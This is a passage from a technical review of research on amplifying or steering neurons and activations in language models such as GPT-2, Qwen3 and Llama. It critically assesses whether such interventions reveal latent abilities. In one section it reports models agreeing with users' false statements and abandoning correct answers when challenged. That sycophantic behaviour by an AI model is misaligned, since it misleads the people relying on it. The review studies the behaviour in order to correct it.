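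What a unit responds to can differ from what it does to the output, because some units mainly detect things in the input and others mainly influence the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored directions that sparse autoencoders had found in two Gemma 2 models on each role, and few scored highly on both. Directions that detected things in the input were mostly in early layers, and those that affected the output were mostly in later ones. One direction in layer 8 responded strongly to the word "primary". Strongly amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying a "hair" direction in layer 22 by a suitable amount produced coherent text about a girl's hair.

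Many neurons also have several unrelated functions, which researchers call polysemanticity. Amplifying such a neuron for its role in adding numbers amplifies its other functions too. The choice of comparison text can make this problem worse. When Akhtar and colleagues searched for positive and negative sentiment neurons by comparing each kind of review with neutral text, 53% of the neurons they found were the same for both. When they compared positive reviews directly with negative ones, they found ten separate neurons for each sentiment. But with only two possible answers, a tester who used the correct label to choose which set to amplify would be giving the model the answer.

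Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem removes differences in subject matter. In *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026) sampled several attempts per problem from Qwen3-1.7B and averaged each neuron's activation over each attempt. They kept neurons whose average was positive in right attempts and negative in wrong ones, or the reverse. They then added a multiple of the difference between the right and wrong averages to each selected neuron's activation, so their method brings in values from other runs instead of only amplifying existing activations. The selected neurons may reflect success or failure without causing it. For instance, a neuron that responds to phrases like "wait, that's wrong" would probably be more active in failed attempts.

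Training can automatically select where to scale activations. Stoehr and colleagues trained the multipliers with a penalty for any departure from normal activations. Many multipliers ended up close to one, and the others showed where scaling mattered. This method selects places directly by their effect, but it requires examples with known right and wrong answers.

Correlation between neurons is another difficulty, because a method that selects neurons that predict an outcome may pick one that doesn't affect the outcome but rises and falls with one that does. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) therefore checks whether the chosen neurons have close matches outside the set, and whether repeating the selection on resampled data finds the same neurons. It also scales random neurons from the same layers for comparison.

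Neurons that affect an answer clearly more than random ones do may still carry no information about the particular question. Yavuz chose 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B for their effect on questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons changed almost nothing. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals made almost no difference, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model's answers depended on these neurons being active, but Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carried information about any particular capital.

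## What happened when researchers turned up task-related neurons?

Akhtar made the most direct attempt to test the weak-activation explanation by amplifying neurons. The first version of the paper, a single-author work from April 2026, starts from the idea that GPT-2 gets sums wrong because its arithmetic neurons contribute too little. If so, scaling up those neurons should make the right answer more probable, and help most when that answer starts with a low probability.

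After a preliminary test on the smaller GPT-2, Akhtar ran the main experiment on GPT-2 Medium. Its 12 tasks covered arithmetic, poetry, code and logic, each at three levels of difficulty. One prompt asked for 847 + 293, another gave the model a verse to complete ("Below the moon's glow"), and a third gave two premises about philosophers and Socrates and left the conclusion open. Akhtar tested each task at 2,016 settings, which combined all 24 layers, seven neuron counts from 3 to 25, and 12 amplification factors from 1.1 to 2.4, for a total of 24,192 across all tasks.

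The main measure was the percentage gain in the probability of the target token. The best setting for each task produced gains of 14% to 28% on arithmetic, 70% on hard poetry, and 5% to 7% on code. Across the 12 tasks, those with lower starting probabilities tended to have larger best gains. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was −0.762 (p = 0.004). The ordinary correlation, which also depends on the size of the differences, was −0.503 and not statistically significant.

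Akhtar uses this pattern to define three zones. The five tasks that started below 0.07 gained 27.85% on average, and the seven that started above 0.10 gained less than 8%. Akhtar expects unpredictable results between 0.07 and 0.10, but no task started in that range. Akhtar originally set the first boundary at 0.05, then moved it to 0.07 because two poetry tasks just above 0.05 behaved like the low group. The zones therefore describe these 12 tasks, and nobody has yet tested whether they predict results on new ones.

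Akhtar infers that GPT-2 has working circuits (groups of neurons that act together) for the low-probability tasks but underuses them, while its circuits for code and logic are already saturated, so amplifying them further adds little. The best argument for this comes from arithmetic, where the starting probabilities were tiny but the gains were unusually consistent across settings. Akhtar argues that amplification should have produced erratic results if GPT-2 had no ability to add.

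Akhtar doesn't expect the 0.07 boundary to hold for other models and accepts that the method can't distinguish logical reasoning from familiar phrasing. Akhtar also acknowledges that the results don't show how to tell, before running any experiments, whether a capability is absent or only weakly expressed.

### Why small probabilities produce large gains

When the starting probability is small, a large percentage gain can still leave the right answer unlikely. On easy arithmetic, the best of the 2,016 settings raised the probability of the right answer from 0.0256 to 0.0329. Greedy decoding would choose that answer only if every other token had a probability below 0.0329. A preliminary test on another small model, Pythia-160M, produced an average gain of 179% on arithmetic, but the highest starting probability was 0.0032, and a gain of that size would raise it to only 0.009. None of Akhtar's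 four measures for the 12 tasks records whether the model's answer changed.

The correlation has a similar problem. Suppose that amplification pushes equally hard on every task, adding $d$ to the logit of the right token and leaving the other logits alone. At a temperature of 1, this multiplies the odds of the right token, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^d$. Its new probability is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^d}{1+p(e^d-1)}$$

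and the relative gain is

$$\frac{p'-p}{p} = \frac{(1-p)(e^d-1)}{1+p(e^d-1)}$$

For $d = 0.25$, the gain is 28% when $p = 0.01$ and 12% when $p = 0.51$. The gain always falls as $p$ rises, so an identical push on all 12 tasks would have produced a Spearman correlation of exactly −1, even if no circuit was more saturated than any other.

Akhtar doesn't report how hard amplification pushed, but we can calculate $d$, the shift in log odds, from the starting probabilities and gains in the paper. These are the results for the best setting on each task:

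| Task | Starting probability | Best probability | Gain | Shift in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, hard | 0.0032 | 0.0037 | 15.7% | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic, medium | 0.0063 | 0.0072 | 13.5% | 0.13 |
| Arithmetic, easy | 0.0256 | 0.0329 | 28.4% | 0.26 |
| Poetry, hard | 0.0630 | 0.1073 | 70.3% | 0.58 |
| Poetry, medium | 0.0660 | 0.0735 | 11.3% | 0.12 |
| Poetry, easy | 0.1517 | 0.1725 | 13.7% | 0.15 |
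| Code, medium | 0.3196 | 0.3365 | 5.3% | 0.08 |
| Logic, hard | 0.3463 | 0.3708 | 7.1% | 0.11 |
| Code, hard | 0.3667 | 0.3913 | 6.7% | 0.10 |
| Logic, easy | 0.4250 | 0.4644 | 9.3% | 0.16 |
| Logic, medium | 0.4737 | 0.5063 | 6.9% | 0.13 |
| Code, easy | 0.5114 | 0.5403 | 5.7% | 0.12 |

Ten of the 12 shifts are between 0.08 and 0.16. When we use the shifts instead of the gains, the correlation with the starting probability weakens from −0.76 to −0.32. With 12 tasks, a correlation at least as strong as −0.32 would occur by chance about 30% of the time. Most of the evidence for saturation therefore comes from dividing by the starting probability.

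Code gained less than an equal push would predict. If it had received the same push as easy arithmetic, it would have gained 12% to 18%. Even the median shift of 0.13 would have given 6% to 9%, slightly more than the actual 5% to 7%. Saturation or a poor choice of neurons for code might account for the difference.

The two largest shifts also occurred on tasks with low starting probabilities, as the saturation account predicts. But hard and medium poetry started at almost the same probability, and one shifted about five times as far as the other. Something other than starting probability must explain that difference.

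Akhtar also cites the entropy neurons found in GPT-2 to support treating low confidence as a sign of an underused circuit. But if those neurons can change the model's confidence without changing its answer, low confidence is weaker evidence about how active the arithmetic neurons are.

### Would other neurons have done as well?

The best of 2,016 settings can look good by luck. If the settings shifted the log odds at random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.04, the best of 2,016 independent settings would shift them by about 0.14, close to the typical value in the table. Settings that share a layer or some neurons aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above zero.

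Akhtar reports no random control, which would show how much of the gain comes from choosing the right neurons. The closest comparison is the first experiment on the smaller GPT-2, which doubled every neuron in one layer. Performance on basic arithmetic rose by 15.3%, about as much as the best targeted setting achieved on medium and hard arithmetic in GPT-2 Medium. Akhtar also noticed that when the model was already tending toward a wrong answer, the doubling made it more wrong and more confident.

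Neurons that respond more to sums than to ordinary prose may just make numbers more likely in general, so amplifying them can raise the probability of wrong answers along with right ones. Suppose number tokens together have 40% of the probability, including 2.5% for 1140 and 5% for 1130. If amplification raises them all proportionally to a total of 51%, then 1140 rises to 3.2% and 1130 to 6.4%. Both gain 28%, and the decision margin stays at −0.69. A model with no procedure for addition could show the same gain consistently across many settings, so consistency is weak evidence that GPT-2 has one.

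In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) also warn that a score based only on the probability of the correct answer can pick out neurons that raise the probability of right and wrong answers together. They instead used four-option questions and scored each neuron by its effect on the correct option's share of the probability among the four. They also shuffled the options three times so that a neuron that merely raised the probability of the letter B wouldn't score well.

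The researchers chose the neurons from five examples per task and tested them on 100 others. The tasks ranged from recognising names to commonsense reasoning, and the models were Llama 2 (7B and 13B) and Baichuan 2 7B. Doubling the activations of 100 helpful neurons raised accuracy by an average of 14% across the tasks in the smaller Llama, 8% in the larger one and 19% in Baichuan. These are relative gains, so a 14% gain would raise accuracy from 50% to 57%. Doubling some helpful neurons' activations and switching off some harmful neurons raised the gains to 17%, 9% and 23%.

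Amplifying random neurons changed average accuracy by less than 1% in all three models. Amplifying the most active neurons also changed it by less than 1% in the two Llama models, but slightly lowered accuracy in Baichuan. Li and colleagues report the best of several mixes of helpful and harmful neurons, which probably inflates the combined gains a little, but they gave the controls the same advantage. These results are much stronger evidence than the GPT-2 results that the choice of neurons matters, and they concern correct answers rather than small changes in probability.

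### Side effects on poetry

Amplifying arithmetic neurons can harm other abilities. When Akhtar scaled 15 of these neurons in layer 8 of GPT-2 Medium by 2.5, a setting that worked well for arithmetic, the fluency of the model's poetry fell by 8 to 12 percentage points. Amplifying the poetry neurons in layer 21 had no meaningful effect on arithmetic. Akhtar's explanation is that a change in layer 8 passes through all the later layers, including those that matter for poetry, while most of the arithmetic is finished by layer 21.

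That would explain why the harm goes only one way, but it doesn't show that arithmetic and poetry compete for the same neurons. Any large disturbance in layer 8 might make poetry less fluent, and ruling this out would require amplifying random neurons in the same layer. The paper is also inconsistent about the harm, because another passage reports that amplifying the layer 8 neurons had almost no effect on poetry.

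The evidence that layer 8 specialises in arithmetic is also mixed. Layer 8 produced the best single result for easy arithmetic, but the best results for medium and hard arithmetic came from layers 22 and 0. Akhtar bases the claim about layer 8 on averages over many settings, which are less affected by one lucky result.

### The sentiment test

The largest reported improvement in actual answers came from a test on film reviews. Akhtar gave 200 reviews to GPT-2 Medium, compared the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word, and measured confidence as the difference between the two probabilities divided by their sum. On the 66 reviews where confidence was below 0.30, the model was right 34.8% of the time. Amplifying ten neurons in layer 21 by a factor of 12 raised that to 93.9%. Only doubling them gave just one more correct answer than leaving them unchanged. Two further samples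 of reviews gave similar results, and the average gain across all three was 57.3 percentage points.

A push towards a single label could explain part of the gain. An accuracy of 34.8% is worse than chance, which suggests that the model favoured one label when the choice was close. If it gave all 66 reviews the same label, 43 of them must have had the other label, and switching every answer to that label would raise accuracy to 65.2%. That increase is about half of the reported gain. To reach 93.9% this way, 62 of the 66 reviews would need to have the same true label.

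But the method alone can explain the whole gain. For each review, Akhtar amplified the neurons that matched its true label, so the intervention supplied the answer and would have worked even if the model had extracted no information from the review.

It also explains why amplification never harmed the confident predictions, which Akhtar takes as strong evidence of saturation. The model was already right about 38 of the 45 reviews in that group, and a push towards the true label could only reinforce those answers. Only the other seven answers could have changed, and for each of those the model gave the wrong label at least four times the probability of the right one. A fairer test would amplify both sets of neurons for every review, so that the result would depend on which set the review had activated more strongly.

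### Steering whole solutions in Qwen3

Dong and colleagues tried to correct long written solutions instead of a single token. Their method, AdaRAS (January 2026), picks 50 neurons, about 0.03% of the total, from those whose activity differs between right and wrong attempts. It adds a fixed value to each one at every step of the solution. The values are the same for every problem, so they can't contain the answer to any particular one.

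Steering sometimes caused errors on problems the model would otherwise have solved, so Dong and colleagues trained a classifier to predict failure from the model's activations as it processed the question. AdaRAS intervenes only when the classifier predicts failure. On problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.83.

In one example, Qwen3-1.7B had to find a bound on the diagonal of a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. It derived a formula and took its smallest value, 80, without checking which rhombuses can exist. With steering, it checked this and reached the right answer, 480.

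AdaRAS raised this model's accuracy by 13.0 percentage points on the 2024 AIME and by 13.6 on the 2025 one. The tests were very small, as the number of problems solved makes clear:

| | AIME 2024 (23 problems) | AIME 2025 (22 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11 | 9 |
| Random neurons | 8 | 6 |
| AdaRAS without the failure predictor | 13 | 10 |
| AdaRAS | 14 | 12 |

Both gains amount to three more problems solved. Even if AdaRAS spoiled no correct solutions, so that only three results changed on each test, all three would change in the same direction one time in four by chance. The model solved three fewer problems on each test when researchers steered random neurons, so the choice of neurons clearly makes some difference. But part of AdaRAS's lead over random steering comes from the harm random steering does, so comparing AdaRAS with no steering is fairer.

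Larger tests give more reliable results. On a set of 150 older AIME problems, AdaRAS raised the number solved from 71 to 79 in Qwen3-1.7B and from 103 to 115 in Qwen3-4B. On 1,319 school-level word problems, the smaller model solved ten more with AdaRAS. Scores rose on all ten benchmarks, including four for programming, although some of the benchmarks share problems.

These results all used greedy decoding, and the benefit nearly disappeared without it. Dong and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen3-4B trained for reasoning. With greedy decoding, AdaRAS helped it solve two more problems on the 2024 AIME and three more on the 2025 one. With the sampling settings that Qwen's developers recommend, accuracy rose by only about one point on each test. Over four runs, that is one more correct solution in 92 attempts on the 2024 test and one more in 88 on the 2025 test. Sampling had already raised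 the unsteered model's scores, so much of what AdaRAS corrected may have been a weakness of greedy decoding.

The wording of the prompt affected scores at least as much as steering did. Removing the phrase "let's think step by step" lowered the number of problems the unsteered Qwen3-1.7B solved from 11 to 7 on the 2024 AIME, but raised it from 9 to 11 on the 2025 AIME. Without the phrase, AdaRAS still added three correct answers on the 2024 test, but none on the 2025 test. In Qwen3-14B, the largest model tested, it added none on the 2024 test and one on the 2025 test.

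### Doubling ten neurons

Liu and colleagues applied amplification to a simpler failure, in which a model agrees with a false statement in a prompt such as "The capital of France is London, right?" They compared prompts containing true and false statements to find neurons that affect whether the model begins its reply with "No" or "Yes", and then doubled the contributions of ten of them.

With this change, Qwen3-4B corrected false statements in 36 of 50 prompts not used to choose the neurons, up from 22. On 200 prompts based on TruthfulQA, its corrections rose from 98 to 126. The effect was larger in Qwen3.5-2B, which went from 103 to 176 on the same 200 prompts. Multiplying by five instead of two made the replies less coherent.

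These tests are much larger than the AIME ones, and the held-out prompts show that the setting also works on examples that weren't used to find it. However, every prompt contained a false statement, so a model that answered "No" to everything would have scored perfectly. Liu and colleagues don't report checking whether the amplified model still agrees with true statements, such as that the capital of France is Paris. They also don't report testing the effect of doubling ten random neurons.

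With ten of these neurons switched off, Qwen3.5-2B agreed that London was the capital of France, but then said that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and Paris is the capital of France. The model could still state the correct capitals, so these neurons seem to affect whether it objects to a statement rather than whether it can recall the facts.

These neurons may also make the model more likely to abandon correct answers. When a user challenged a correct answer, Qwen3.5-2B abandoned it on 11 of 30 questions, but on none with 20 of these neurons turned off. Doubling them might therefore make this happen more often, which would offset some of the benefit.

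In the same experiments, Liu and colleagues found neurons in Qwen3-4B that responded to swapped digits in a sum, but amplifying those neurons didn't change the model's behaviour.

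## Does a model's confidence predict which failures can be reversed?

Amplifying or steering neurons corrected some wrong answers and left others unchanged. Akhtar's confidence zones for GPT-2 are based on the guess that interventions can reverse the failures where the model was least confident. This guess leads to different predictions depending on what "least confident" means.

### Probability, uncertainty and deficit

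When the decision margin is negative, we can call its size the deficit. Here are three invented runs in which a model gets 847 + 293 wrong:

| Run | Probability of 1140 | Strongest rival | Other answers | Entropy (nats) | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 0.02 | 0.03 | 95 at 0.01 each | 4.56 | 0.41 |
| Strong rival | 0.02 | 0.48 | 50 at 0.01 each | 2.73 | 3.18 |
| Near tie | 0.45 | 0.55 | None | 0.69 | 0.20 |

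Suppose an intervention raises the logit of 1140 by 0.5 and leaves the other logits unchanged. It corrects the scattered run and the near tie but not the run with the strong rival. The probability of 1140 wouldn't have predicted this, since it is the same in the scattered run and the run with the strong rival. Entropy would have been a worse predictor, because the near tie has the lowest entropy but is the easiest to reverse.

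*HARP* (2024) measures a model's hesitation with entropy because the ratio of the two highest probabilities ignores all the other tokens. Entropy is a reasonable measure of hesitation, but whether an intervention reverses an answer depends mainly on the gap between the right token and its strongest rival. That gap determines only how large a push is needed, so a researcher also has to know how large a push the intervention supplies.

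### Amplifying evidence and rules

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, measured both quantities in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one kind of failure they studied, the model replaces a fact given in the prompt, such as the year 2024, with something else. In the other, it breaks a rule given in the prompt, such as a required output format.

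Chen and colleagues isolated the part of each attention update that comes from the tokens of the fact or rule:

$$B = \sum_{\text{heads}} \; \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{fact or rule}} \alpha_s V_s W_O$$

Here $\alpha_s$ is a head's attention to token $s$, and $V_s W_O$ is the vector the head copies from that token.

They first weakened the evidence's contribution at choices the models had made correctly. In Qwen, removing it lowered the median margin from 8.2 to −1.1 and changed 57% of the chosen tokens, while removing the contribution of other text changed 9%.

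They then turned to choices the models had got wrong, and added the contribution again, multiplied by a weight $\beta$. The original run is $\beta = 0$, so $\beta = 2$ means two extra copies. These are the shares of wrong choices that switched to the right token:

| Failing choices | Median margin before | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=2$ | $\beta=4$ | $\beta=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | −3.0 | 28.2% | 43.7% | 41.7% | 38.8% |
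| Real hallucinations | −5.4 | 10.0% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Real hallucinations, random direction | −5.4 | 5.0% | 6.2% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Broken rules | −14.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The real hallucinations come from RAGTruth, a collection of annotated errors in text that language models wrote from supplied documents. The percentages imply samples of only 103 cases of ignored evidence and 80 real hallucinations.

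At a margin of −3, the rival token is about 20 times as probable as the right one. The ratio is about 220 at −5.4 and about 2 million at −14.6. The order of the results fits the idea that small deficits are easier to reverse. An equally large push in a random direction did little, so the direction mattered too.

Stronger amplification didn't always improve the margin. For ignored evidence, the median margin rose from −3.0 to −0.6 at $\beta = 4$, then fell to −2.8 at $\beta = 16$. But the share of full responses that gave the right fact kept rising, to 58.3%, possibly because a model can begin with a different token and still arrive at the fact. On the real hallucinations, 28.8% of continuations gave the right fact without amplification. At $\beta = 4$ the share was 57.5%, compared with 25.0% for the random direction.

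### Predicting how much amplification is needed

Chen and colleagues also derived a prediction for each failure. Let $S$ be the rate at which the margin rises as $\beta$ increases from zero. For small changes, the margin follows a straight line:

$$m(\beta) \approx m(0) + \beta S$$

The model should switch to the right token when this reaches zero, which happens at

$$\hat\beta = -\frac{m(0)}{S}$$

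If the margin is −3 and each extra copy adds 1.5, two copies should be enough. If each copy adds only 0.1, it would take 30.

The predicted and actual outcomes agreed in 79% of cases. Part of that agreement was easy to achieve, because the formula predicted that almost none of the rule failures would recover, and none did. A better test used prompts in which the model had to infer from examples how to label film reviews or classify questions by type. One extra copy fixed 59.5% of the wrong labels that the formula predicted it would fix, and 0.4% of the others. The straight line is less accurate for large changes. At $\beta = 16$ it predicted that 69.9% of the ignored-evidence failures would recover, but 58.3% did.

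This is good evidence that reversal depends on the deficit and the size of the push together, but it doesn't let us predict reversal from confidence. $S$ is the effect of a tiny version of the same intervention, so the formula extrapolates from a small intervention to a larger one. The calculation also requires knowing the right token.

The deficit alone predicts much less. Chen and colleagues found that, among failures with similar deficits, 6.5% of the wrong labels recovered, compared with 47.6% of the cases of ignored evidence and 58.8% of the real hallucinations.

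Chen and colleagues emphasise the large deficits in the broken-rule cases, but amplification's very small effect on the margin also matters. One extra copy improved the median margin by only about 0.1, compared with 1.0 for ignored evidence, and in Qwen it worsened the margin by 0.61. Sixteen copies improved the overall median by 2.9, which still left the rival about 120,000 times as probable as the right token. If each copy had added 1.0, as the first one did for ignored evidence, sixteen would have closed the gap.

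### What a large deficit can mean

The size of a deficit, even one of 14.6, is poor evidence that the model can't do what the rule requires. Chen and colleagues produced a larger deficit at choices where the model had followed the rule. Removing the rule's contribution from those choices took Qwen's median margin from +4.6 to −16.3, with the weights unchanged. A large deficit can therefore arise because one contribution is absent from a run, even when the model has the ability. This doesn't show that the models could have followed the rules they broke.

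A strong rival can also produce a large deficit. For instance, the rule might require a reply to begin with a bracket, while the model strongly tends to begin with ordinary prose. The confident errors that Simhi and colleagues found on facts the models knew could arise in the same way.

Or the researcher may have amplified the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues amplified attention's direct contribution from the rule's tokens at the moment of choice. But a rule can also affect the text before the choice, which amplification at that moment comes too late to change. When they removed the rule's contribution throughout a response, the first change in the text came before the choice in 47% to 56% of cases.

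Whether steering works also depends on the layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that are present in a model's middle layers but don't line up with its output there. Steering these concepts worked in late layers but had no effect in the middle ones. A researcher who followed the usual advice and tried only a middle layer could wrongly conclude that the model lacked the concept.

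### Steering partway through a solution

In a long solution, the chance of reaching the right answer can change with every token. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) found that a single token could take GPT-3.5 from low to high confidence in a final answer. *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) examined whether such changes affect how easily a model can be steered, using Llama-3.2 3B Instruct prompted to think step by step.

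In one problem, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model has to find the profit or loss if it sells for 25.75. Llama correctly calculated that the book cost 25, which makes the answer a 3% profit. It then wrote that it would "calculate the loss" and gave 3% loss as its answer.

At each token of this solution, Zur and colleagues substituted other likely tokens, had the model finish the solution many times, and recorded how often it reached each answer. They also built a steering vector from the difference in average activations between 500 solutions that ended in the right answer and 500 that didn't. They added this vector from a given token onward, generated ten continuations, and measured how much the share of right answers differed from the share expected without steering.

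Steering worked fairly well until the word "loss" and hardly at all afterward. Across this solution's tokens, steering success correlated with the unsteered probability of the right answer (r = 0.57, both on a logarithmic scale).

Zur and colleagues conclude that models are easiest to steer when they are least certain. However, the correlation is with the probability of the right answer, which is different from uncertainty because a model that is sure of the right answer also gives it a high probability.

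Steering with a constant effect on the log odds would also produce much the same pattern. Suppose steering always adds 2 to the log odds of the right answer. If the answer's probability is 20%, steering raises it to 65%, a gain of 45 percentage points, but if its probability is 0.1%, steering raises it to only 0.7%. Steering would seem to stop working after "loss" even though its effect on the log odds hadn't changed. Akhtar's percentage gains have the opposite problem, since they look largest for the least likely answers.

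The findings of Zur and colleagues also warrant caution because the model was uncertain on the problems they chose, and their most accurate vectors came from near the end of the solutions, where the answer had probably already appeared in the text. These vectors may therefore represent the answer and little of the reasoning that leads to it.

An answer can also be predictable before the model starts reasoning and still be easy to change. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions. On most tasks, a probe could predict the final answer from activations before the model had written any reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9. Adding the probe's direction to the activations while the model reasoned still often flipped the answer, and did so more often than adding a vector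 of the same size at right angles to it.

Some of these flips may have happened only as the model wrote its final answer, because Cox and colleagues were still steering it then. They also had little success with the one model they tried that was trained specifically to reason. Their results still count against a simple rule that steering works only before a model has settled on an answer.

### Making a model doubt its answer

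Researchers can also try to make a model less confident and let it find the correction itself. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues did this in three reasoning models with 32 billion weights (*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, 2026). They had each model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 every time it proposed an answer.

These ratings were only weakly related to whether the model stopped there or kept checking (a rank correlation of 0.15, out of a possible maximum of about 0.59). The entropy of the sentence containing the answer was not significantly related to stopping. But in Olmo 3 32B, adding the direction that separates high from low ratings lowered the probability that the next word would be one like "Wait" or "But" by 22 percentage points, and subtracting it raised that probability by 36 points.

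Steering the models towards doubt partway through a solution made them propose an answer 4.75 more times on average, but changed their accuracy little. In about 87% of unsteered solutions, the model proposed only one distinct answer, however many times it checked, so the extra doubt probably led mostly to more checks of the same answer.

Doubt is more useful right after a mistake. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) had four models solve mathematics problems and rate their confidence after each step. Theron kept problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts. Claude Opus 5.5, given the reference solutions, found the first wrong step in each failed attempt. Theron then cut the attempt off after that step, replaced the model's ratings with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. As a control, Theron did the same after correct steps in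 correct solutions.

| Model | Errors repaired, 95% → 10% rating | Correct solutions kept, 95% → 10% rating | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% → 27.5% | 92.6% → 89.1% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% → 20.8% | 81.8% → 68.8% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% → 8.4% | 69.7% → 62.1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 2.0% → 24.5% | 93.8% → 75.7% | 45% |

The low rating helped every model repair errors, and it made every model spoil some correct solutions. The last column gives the share of flagged steps that must really be wrong for the low rating to do more good than harm. For Llama, the rating repairs an extra 10.2% of errors and spoils an extra 13.0% of correct solutions, so the break-even point is

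$$\frac{13.0}{10.2 + 13.0} = 56\%$$

Telling the models to recheck their work whenever the rating was below 50% increased both effects in Llama. With the low rating, Llama repaired 32.5% of errors but kept only 53.4% of correct solutions, compared with 76.2% with the high rating.

The models' own confidence ratings can't show where to put the marker, because a model can respond to doubt and still fail to express any when it makes a mistake. Ratings at the first wrong step averaged between 95% and 99.9%. Among steps at the same position, the ratings separated wrong steps from sound ones hardly better than chance (AUROC 0.50 to 0.56).

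Theron's results also show that a model can have an ability and still be hard to correct. The models had solved all of these problems on other attempts, and lucky guesses are unlikely on mathematics problems with open-ended answers. Even with the low rating and the instruction to recheck, more than 60% of continuations from a wrong step failed.

Steering can also move a model away from a right answer. When Cox and colleagues did this, one model supported its new answer by claiming that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The original answer was easy to reverse, but reversing it didn't reveal any hidden knowledge about Messi. How easily an intervention changes an answer depends on how much the model initially favors that answer over the new one and how strongly the intervention pushes toward the new one. Neither shows whether the model could have worked out the new answer itself.

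## If an intervention restores the answer, was the ability already there?

When an intervention turns a wrong answer into a right one, it is natural to conclude that the model could do the task all along. The argument has three premises:

- The intervention leaves the weights unchanged.
- It adds no information about the answer.
- The answer becomes correct.

If all three hold, the ability must have come from the weights.

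The premise about weights is true by definition, but it supports the argument less than it seems to. In GPT-2, a layer's weights include a constant vector that it adds to the residual stream. Adding the same vector to the stream on every run has the same effect as changing that constant, so a researcher could describe the change as steering or as a little training. The argument therefore depends mostly on what the intervention adds from outside the model and on why the new answer is correct.

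### Steering on known and unknown facts

Simhi and colleagues rely on this argument in *HACK* to check their sorting of facts into those a model got right six times out of six and those it never got right. They reasoned that steering can correct an error only if the model has stored the fact, because steering doesn't use any outside source of facts.

For each kind of error, they averaged activations at the last token of right answers and subtracted the average for wrong answers. They then added a multiple of this difference to the outputs of the 48 attention heads that best separated right answers from wrong ones. These are the shares of errors on held-out TriviaQA questions that steering corrected, across four kinds of prompt opening:

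| Model | Errors on known facts | Errors on unknown facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.1–21.2% | 4.7–6.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4–16.8% | 4.7–7.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 13.6–18.5% | 6.2–7.4% |

The difference is good evidence that the labels reflect something real. But if steering can correct an error only when the model has stored the fact, the last column should be zero. The corrections in that column matter more than their low rate suggests, because errors on unknown facts are much more common. When the prompt asked for accuracy, Llama made about 35 errors on known facts and 306 on unknown ones per 1,000 questions. At the correction rates for that prompt, steering would correct about 6 of the 35 and 14 of the 306, so about seven in ten of the corrected answers would involve facts that Llama supposedly lacks.

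Llama may have learned some of those facts, since six answers can miss a fact that a model recalls only occasionally. Other corrections may be luck. For example, Mistral answered that the Java Trench is in the Pacific Ocean, but it is in the Indian Ocean. If an intervention moves the model away from "Pacific", only a few other oceans remain as possible answers.

The corrections on known facts are also hard to interpret. A change of prompt had induced those errors, so steering may only have undone the effect of the new prompt. The model's six earlier right answers already show that it had the ability in these cases, and steering adds little evidence. Steering with a random vector of the same size would show how many of these errors almost any disturbance would correct. Each group also had its own steering vector, which could account for part of the difference between the groups. Trying both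 vectors on both groups would settle that.

A vector that separates right answers from wrong ones may not represent correctness. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, built one in a similar way and added it to Gemma-3-4B on questions about social bias and safety. The vector favoured whichever answer was already more probable, right or wrong. In a related test, they trained a probe only to tell which of two wrong answers Qwen2.5-7B preferred, and it picked the right answer to 78% of science questions. A direction that tracks a model's preferences is easily mistaken for one that tracks the truth, because models usually prefer right answers.

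A vector that strengthens the leading answer adds no facts, but it can correct an error only if the right answer was already ahead in some sense. For example, the right answer could be ahead in total probability but split among several wordings, so that greedy decoding picks a wrong answer that has only one wording.

### Problems that six attempts missed

In *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026), Zhou, Shah and colleagues restored answers with interventions that contain no information about the problem. They gave four open-weight models, with 3 to 12 billion weights, 1,000 problems from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH (competition problems) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions with up to ten options). They sampled six solutions per problem at a temperature of 0.7 and set aside the problems for which all six were wrong. These made up 5% to 8% of the GSM8K problems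 and 29% to 44% of the MATH problems.

They then made six more attempts with greedy decoding. One was an ordinary run. In each of the other five, they overwrote the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, at layer 26, with one of these:

- zeros
- a random vector of the same length as the original
- a random direction
- the original numbers in shuffled order
- the activations from the start of the text

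These are drastic changes. In Qwen2.5-3B, the random vector was at right angles to the normal activations, and the difference grew through the remaining layers. Yet on 10.3% to 22.9% of the mathematics problems that all six samples had missed, at least one of the six greedy runs succeeded. The ordinary greedy run alone solved at most 5.9% of them.

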